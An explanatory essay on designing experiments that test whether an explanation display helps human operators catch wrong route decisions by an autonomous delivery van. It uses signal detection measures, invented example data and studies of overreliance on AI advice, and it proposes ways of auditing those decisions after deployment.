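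The wrong decisions should include each kind of error the display is supposed to reveal, such as an old map, a missing rule about schools or a deadline that no longer applies. Some should come with plausible explanations. For example, "Taking Park Street because the bridge is closed" is true and sounds sensible even if Park Street now ends at a building site. In the experiment reported in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022), whenever the virtual agent suggested a wrong answer, its explanation supported that answer.

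Operators should not be able to identify the wrong decisions from incidental cues. If "Map is a year old" appears only beside bad routes, operators will learn to object to the message without judging the route. Some of the sound routes therefore need old maps too. Mishra and colleagues took a similar precaution with an AI that assessed each car's photographs and specifications separately. Its overall advice was right for 75% of the cars whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right.

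A working van would make errors in far fewer than one in four decisions. If it made one in a hundred, an operator would have to judge about 1,000 decisions to see ten errors. The one-in-four rate makes the test practical but, as in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, keeps operators unusually alert. The results can show which display is better, but they will probably overstate how many errors operators would catch on the road.

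### Recording the judgement

The operator should accept the van's decision or object to it before she learns how it turned out. Once she has seen the van stop at the building site, she can easily say that the turn was wrong. The recording therefore stops at the last moment when she could have intervened, and she gets only as much time to answer as she would have had before the junction. Telling her the right answers during the test would teach her about the van, so the test would measure that learning as well as the display.

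It helps to ask the operator briefly why she objected. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students had to justify in writing how they handled an AI's suggestions for their work, some of which were flawed. Some rejected a theory because it didn't suit their argument and overlooked the more basic question of whether it was valid. Likewise, an operator who objects to the building-site route because she dislikes side streets is right by luck, and will probably object to the next good detour too.

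The designer also needs to know whether operators looked at the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports a study in which the researchers assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, but the data showed otherwise. A display that nobody reads needs a different fix from one that people read and misunderstand, although both may produce the same number of errors. Designers can distinguish the two cases by tracking operators' eye movements or recording which details they open.

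Asking the operator for an answer every time makes her consider every decision, but at work she can accept one by doing nothing, perhaps while looking at another van. A second, longer session can test her under those conditions by having her supervise several vans and intervene only when she wants to.

### Varying the display and the operator's knowledge

The designer randomly assigns each operator to the new display or the old one, and randomly chooses who gets a briefing on the roads or the van's rules. This avoids the weakness of the two separate RoboLeader experiments. Comparing the four groups shows whether the display helps newcomers, experienced operators or both.

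Designers can easily leave out a control group without the new display, especially when they are choosing between several new versions. In *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, Price (2012) tested ways of showing how confident a decision aid was in its advice. The displays did not differ in their effects on trust, and people who saw no confidence information performed as well as those who did. Without the control group, Price would have learned only that no version was better than the others.

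Changing what operators know can accidentally change which decisions are appropriate. For example, the toll tunnel is the wrong choice by the joint standard only if the operator knows that the customer has dropped the deadline. The designer should therefore give every group the facts that the van lacks, and vary only the lessons about how the van decides or the facts it already has, such as the bridge closure.

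All other instructions should be the same for everyone. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. Both what they learned before the task and the design of the information they saw during it affected how well they detected errors. If only the group with the new display gets a careful introduction, any improvement may come from the introduction rather than the display.

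### Separating better judgement from readiness to accept

Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, turns the counts into separate measures of sensitivity and response bias. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI and have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. For the van, a hit is an objection to a wrong decision. The hit rate is the share of wrong decisions that the operator objects to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of appropriate decisions that she objects to. The formulas are:

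*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The higher *d*′ is, the better the operator tells wrong decisions from appropriate ones. Response bias, *c*, is positive if she leans towards accepting decisions and negative if she leans towards objecting.

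Here is an invented result for the 40 decisions.

| | No display | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections to the 30 appropriate decisions | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Objections to the 10 wrong decisions | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 0.78 | 0.76 | 1.81 |
| Response bias, *c* | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Correct judgements | 67.5% | 75% | 85% |

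Without a display, *z*(0.60) is 0.253 and *z*(0.30) is −0.524. Their difference gives a *d*′ of 0.78, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, gives a *c* of 0.14.

Operators judge three more decisions correctly with display A, but they tell good routes from bad ones about as well as before, since *d*′ has hardly changed. They object less to both, as the rise in *c* from 0.14 to 0.90 shows. They make six fewer false alarms and three more misses, and the total improves only because appropriate decisions are three times as common as wrong ones. An operator who accepted all 40 decisions without looking would also score 75%.

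If half the decisions were wrong and the rates stayed the same, display A would lower accuracy from 65% to 60%. It can also do harm when errors are rare, if they are serious. For example, if each false alarm wastes ten minutes, display A saves an hour by preventing six of them, but the three extra misses waste more than an hour if each wastes over 20 minutes.

Display B reduces false alarms as much as display A does, and operators using it also catch one more wrong decision than they did without a display. They have become somewhat more inclined to accept decisions, but the rise in *d*′ shows that they are also better at choosing which ones to accept.

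If each column came from one operator, the difference of 1.03 in *d*′ between display B and no display would have a standard error of about 0.7, so it could easily be due to chance. With 20 operators in each group, the standard error due to the small number of decisions falls to about 0.16, although differences between the operators add to it.

If an operator catches all ten errors, the rate is 1, and *z*(1) is infinite. A common correction adds half an objection to the count and one decision to the total, which turns 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11, or 0.95. The designer applies the same correction to every rate.

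The formulas also assume that the operator's doubts about sound decisions and about wrong ones follow bell curves of equal width. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) measures sensitivity with *A*′, which doesn't use bell curves and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. In the invented case, *A*′ is 0.73 without a display, 0.72 with display A and 0.88 with display B, which leads to the same conclusion.

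Readers comparing studies need to check what each one counts as a hit. Here, a negative *c* means that people tend to object, but in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, it means that they tend to accept advice.

### Why ratings can't replace the test

Asking operators how much they trust, like or understand a display is much easier than counting their errors. Silva and colleagues did both in one experiment. A virtual agent helped 286 participants answer questions about imaginary people. Seven groups received different kinds of explanation, such as a flow chart, similar past cases or the probability of each answer, and an eighth received none. The agent was wrong on five of the 14 main questions.

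Participants who found the agent more explainable also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.56, but the correlation between explainability and correct answers was only 0.15. The kind of explanation clearly affected explainability ratings but had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people followed the agent's advice, right or wrong. The experiment therefore gives designers no reason to expect better decisions from the highest-rated explanation, which described how the facts would have to change for the second most likely answer to become the most likely.

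Even the weak link with accuracy may not mean that understanding improved anyone's answers. Participants saw the correct answer and their running score after each question and filled in the questionnaires at the end, so people who had done well may have rated the explanations more favorably. The group that saw no explanations still rated the agent's explainability 158 on average, on a scale from 30 to 210, while the group that saw probabilities rated it 145.

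Confidence is also a poor guide to whether an explanation helps people judge decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles. The participants got 37% right on their own, 50% after seeing an AI's answer and 49% after seeing an explanation of it. Their confidence rose significantly only when they read the explanation, even though it did not improve their accuracy.

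People may even rate the less effective design higher. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared eight styles of AI response in a fact-checking task and found that the styles people preferred were consistently not the ones that helped them most. A designer can use ratings to find confusing wording or to learn whether operators will tolerate a display all day, but not to decide whether it improves judgement.

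### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

In research on AI advice, overreliance means accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026). These are the same errors as misses and false alarms. Recent evidence on whether explanations cause overreliance is mixed.

Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment produced a real counterpart of display A. Each of 240 participants judged 16 cars. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict on the price. The others also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and specifications, a written explanation, or both.

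| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

When calculated from these averages, *d*′ rose only from 0.31 to 0.38, while *c* rose from 0.31 to 0.56. Participants made more correct decisions mainly because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. All the groups still scored below 75%, the score they would have got by following the AI every time.

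The separate verdicts did the clearest harm, reducing the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 41.9% to 35.8%. The effect appeared only when the two verdicts agreed. Rejections of wrong advice then fell from 37.5% to 25%, although agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right. Both verdicts came from the same language model and could share its mistakes. A van that displayed "Map: clear" beside "Route planner: clear" would create the same false impression if the planner relied on that map.

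Written explanations had a milder effect. With them, people followed more of the correct advice, and their rejections of wrong advice fell only from 40% to 37.7%, which could easily be chance. But the effects on correct and wrong advice did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

Silva and colleagues found no sign that explanations changed how often people accepted wrong advice, but Cohen and colleagues found a benefit in one experiment. Eighty people answered logic questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it on 62.5% of the questions it got right, and answered correctly on 27.5% of those it got wrong. With explanations written by a language model, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%.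 Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's 60%.

The improvement in overall accuracy is more reliable than the improvement in recovery from the AI's errors. The paper gives exactly the same test statistic for both, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. People still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

The same researchers compared aids for visual puzzles. People who read a language model's explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw the probability of each answer recovered from 37.5%. The differences between the types of aid were not quite statistically significant.

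A likely reason the results differ between tasks is that some explanations are easier to check than others. In the logic task, people can compare each step of the argument with the text of the question. To check a verbal explanation of a visual pattern, they may have to solve most of the puzzle. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Cohen and colleagues changed both the task and the AI model between their experiments, so they can't confirm that ease of checking caused the difference.

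The source and time of a report that a bridge is closed may be worth showing, ideally with a link to the bridge camera. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research that supports this. Explanations increased people's trust in both correct and incorrect answers, while clickable sources helped them rely on correct answers and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones.

### Ways to reduce overreliance

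Any remedy needs the same test as the display itself. A warning, the obvious remedy, can be as indiscriminate as reassurance. Suppose the screen displays "Check this decision carefully" beside all 40 of the van's choices, and operators then object to 15 of the 30 appropriate ones and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. They miss two errors instead of four, but *d*′ is 0.84, hardly better than the 0.78 without a display. The warning has mostly made them more willing to object, and their accuracy falls from 67.5% to 57.5%.

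**Evidence against the decision.** A display could put a route's weakest point beside its advantages, such as "15 minutes faster, but nobody has checked Park Street since last year". *It Matters How You Say It* gives this some support. Adversarial styles of response improved people's accuracy in its fact-checking task, apparently because they prompted closer scrutiny, although two other styles improved it more. The evidence has to be specific to the decision, or operators will treat it like the general warning.

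Showing a conflict may not be enough either. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which people questioned an AI more when its visual and written explanations conflicted. But Mishra and colleagues' participants were no more likely to reject wrong advice when they could see that the AI's verdicts disagreed. They weren't told what the disagreement meant for the reliability of the advice. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and explaining the conflict, but have not tested this.

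A system can also show the evidence without recommending a decision. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked without AI, some received an AI's recommendation, with or without further help, and others could explore the evidence without a recommendation. All the groups given a recommendation were more inclined to say that the theme was present than the group without AI. The group given only evidence did not differ significantly from the group without AI, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given only a recommendation.

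Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, so the extra 20 seconds did not clearly improve accuracy. Benk and Miller also counted finding a theme as a hit, so the change in bias they reported isn't a direct measure of how readily people accept AI advice. This remedy suits planning better than driving. A dispatcher choosing tomorrow's routes could study the closures before seeing the van's proposal, but an operator watching the van turn has already seen its choice.

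An operator who has to choose a route before seeing the van's can't simply adopt its answer. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions, such methods have reduced overreliance more dependably than explanations have. But in a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, three ways of forcing people to think first all failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought.

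Committing to an answer can also make someone harder to correct. In Cohen and colleagues' three-stage study, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. This resistance helps only if confident people are usually right. An operator with 20 vans also wouldn't have time to give her own route at every turn, so the designer might ask for it only when the delivery is medicine or the action can't be undone.

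Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested questions that people had to answer before reviewing an AI's work. The 214 participants used an AI that wrote a plan and a draft for each writing task. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. But participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, and combining the two appeared to bring no advantage.

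For the van, the question might be "What has to be true for this route to work?" An operator who answers "Park Street has to be open at both ends" has identified what she needs to check. Nobody has shown that the result for writing also holds for driving, but the question takes little time to ask and would also suit plans made by language-model agents.

Asking people to justify accepting a suggestion may achieve less. In *Think Before You Accept*, students defended flawed suggestions with phrases such as "worth adding", and some repeated the AI's own rationale. An operator could likewise copy the agent's reason, such as "avoids the closed bridge", without checking it.

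*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving users supporting explanations only when their trust is low. The aim is to reduce under-reliance without an equal rise in overreliance, since this avoids reassuring people who are already too trusting. But low trust may be justified, for example when a passenger's car brakes late.

**Independent judgements.** Another option is to stop asking operators to evaluate the machine's advice. *Beyond AI advice* describes an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge the same question separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. Suppose people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance of a correct result is then:

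(0.7 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.826

The combination scores about 83%, slightly better than the AI alone. But the person and the AI would disagree in 38% of cases, and each of those would need a second operator. If everyone relies on the same city report, their errors won't be independent and the advantage will shrink. The arrangement makes sense for a few important yes-or-no questions, such as whether a bridge is safe for a heavy vehicle.

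### Checking decisions after deployment

Operators may judge differently once the display is in daily use, because they will see fewer errors than in the test, get used to the messages and be busier. Benk and Miller found a change even within one short experiment. In the second half, people who received recommendations, with or without explanations, set a lower threshold for saying that a theme was present than they had in the first half, while people who received no recommendations didn't.

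For each decision, the software should record what the display showed, whether the operator intervened and what information was available to her and the van at the time. Reviewers should judge the decision by that information, not by how the journey ended, and without knowing whether the operator accepted it. They can then compare their judgments with the record to find needless overrides and faults that operators let through.

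Needless overrides are the easier errors to find because every override leaves a record. But the record doesn't show how the van's own route would have gone, so reviewers have to reconstruct that from traffic records or rerun the decision in simulation. Needless overrides can be common. In a study by Mishra and colleagues, participants rejected the AI's advice in 30.5% of their decisions, and about two-thirds of those rejections were mistakes.

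Faults that operators let through are harder to count. A van stuck at a building site will attract attention, but an unnecessary toll or a route past a school may not. Reviewers therefore need to check a random sample of accepted decisions as well as complaints and accidents.

Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 decisions in a month and operators override 200 of them. Reviewers find that 130 overrides were needless and 70 were justified. They also check 490 of the 9,800 accepted decisions, one in 20, and find five wrong. That suggests about 100 of the accepted decisions were wrong, so operators caught 70 of roughly 170 errors, or 41%. If the company had counted only three reported breakdowns as missed errors, it would have concluded that operators caught 96%.

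The estimate is still rough because the sample contains only five errors. The real number of accepted faults could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 230, and the hit rate from 23% to 69%. The company can narrow these ranges by reviewing more decisions, especially on routes with old maps or other known weaknesses. It then has to weight the results so that these routes don't count for more than their share of the traffic.

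A survey of operators' trust can't replace this review. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) examined six studies and found that people's reported trust and their behaviour don't always change together. In the one experiment that deliberately exposed people to AI errors, their reliance fell less than their trust ratings did. After a widely discussed accident, operators might likewise say they are wary of the van but still accept nearly everything it does.

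Companies may prefer a simpler check, such as confirming that a display exists and operators have completed their training. Regulators face the same choice when checking the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while testing people in the many settings where they oversee AI takes a lot of resources.

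A company can limit the cost by running the full test before launch and a smaller one whenever the review shows a change. If needless overrides increase after a software update, operators may not have learned the van's new rules. If overrides become rare but the sample still contains faults, operators may have stopped checking. The designer can add the decisions that operators misjudged to the next test, along with similar decisions that were sound, and see whether a revised display helps.
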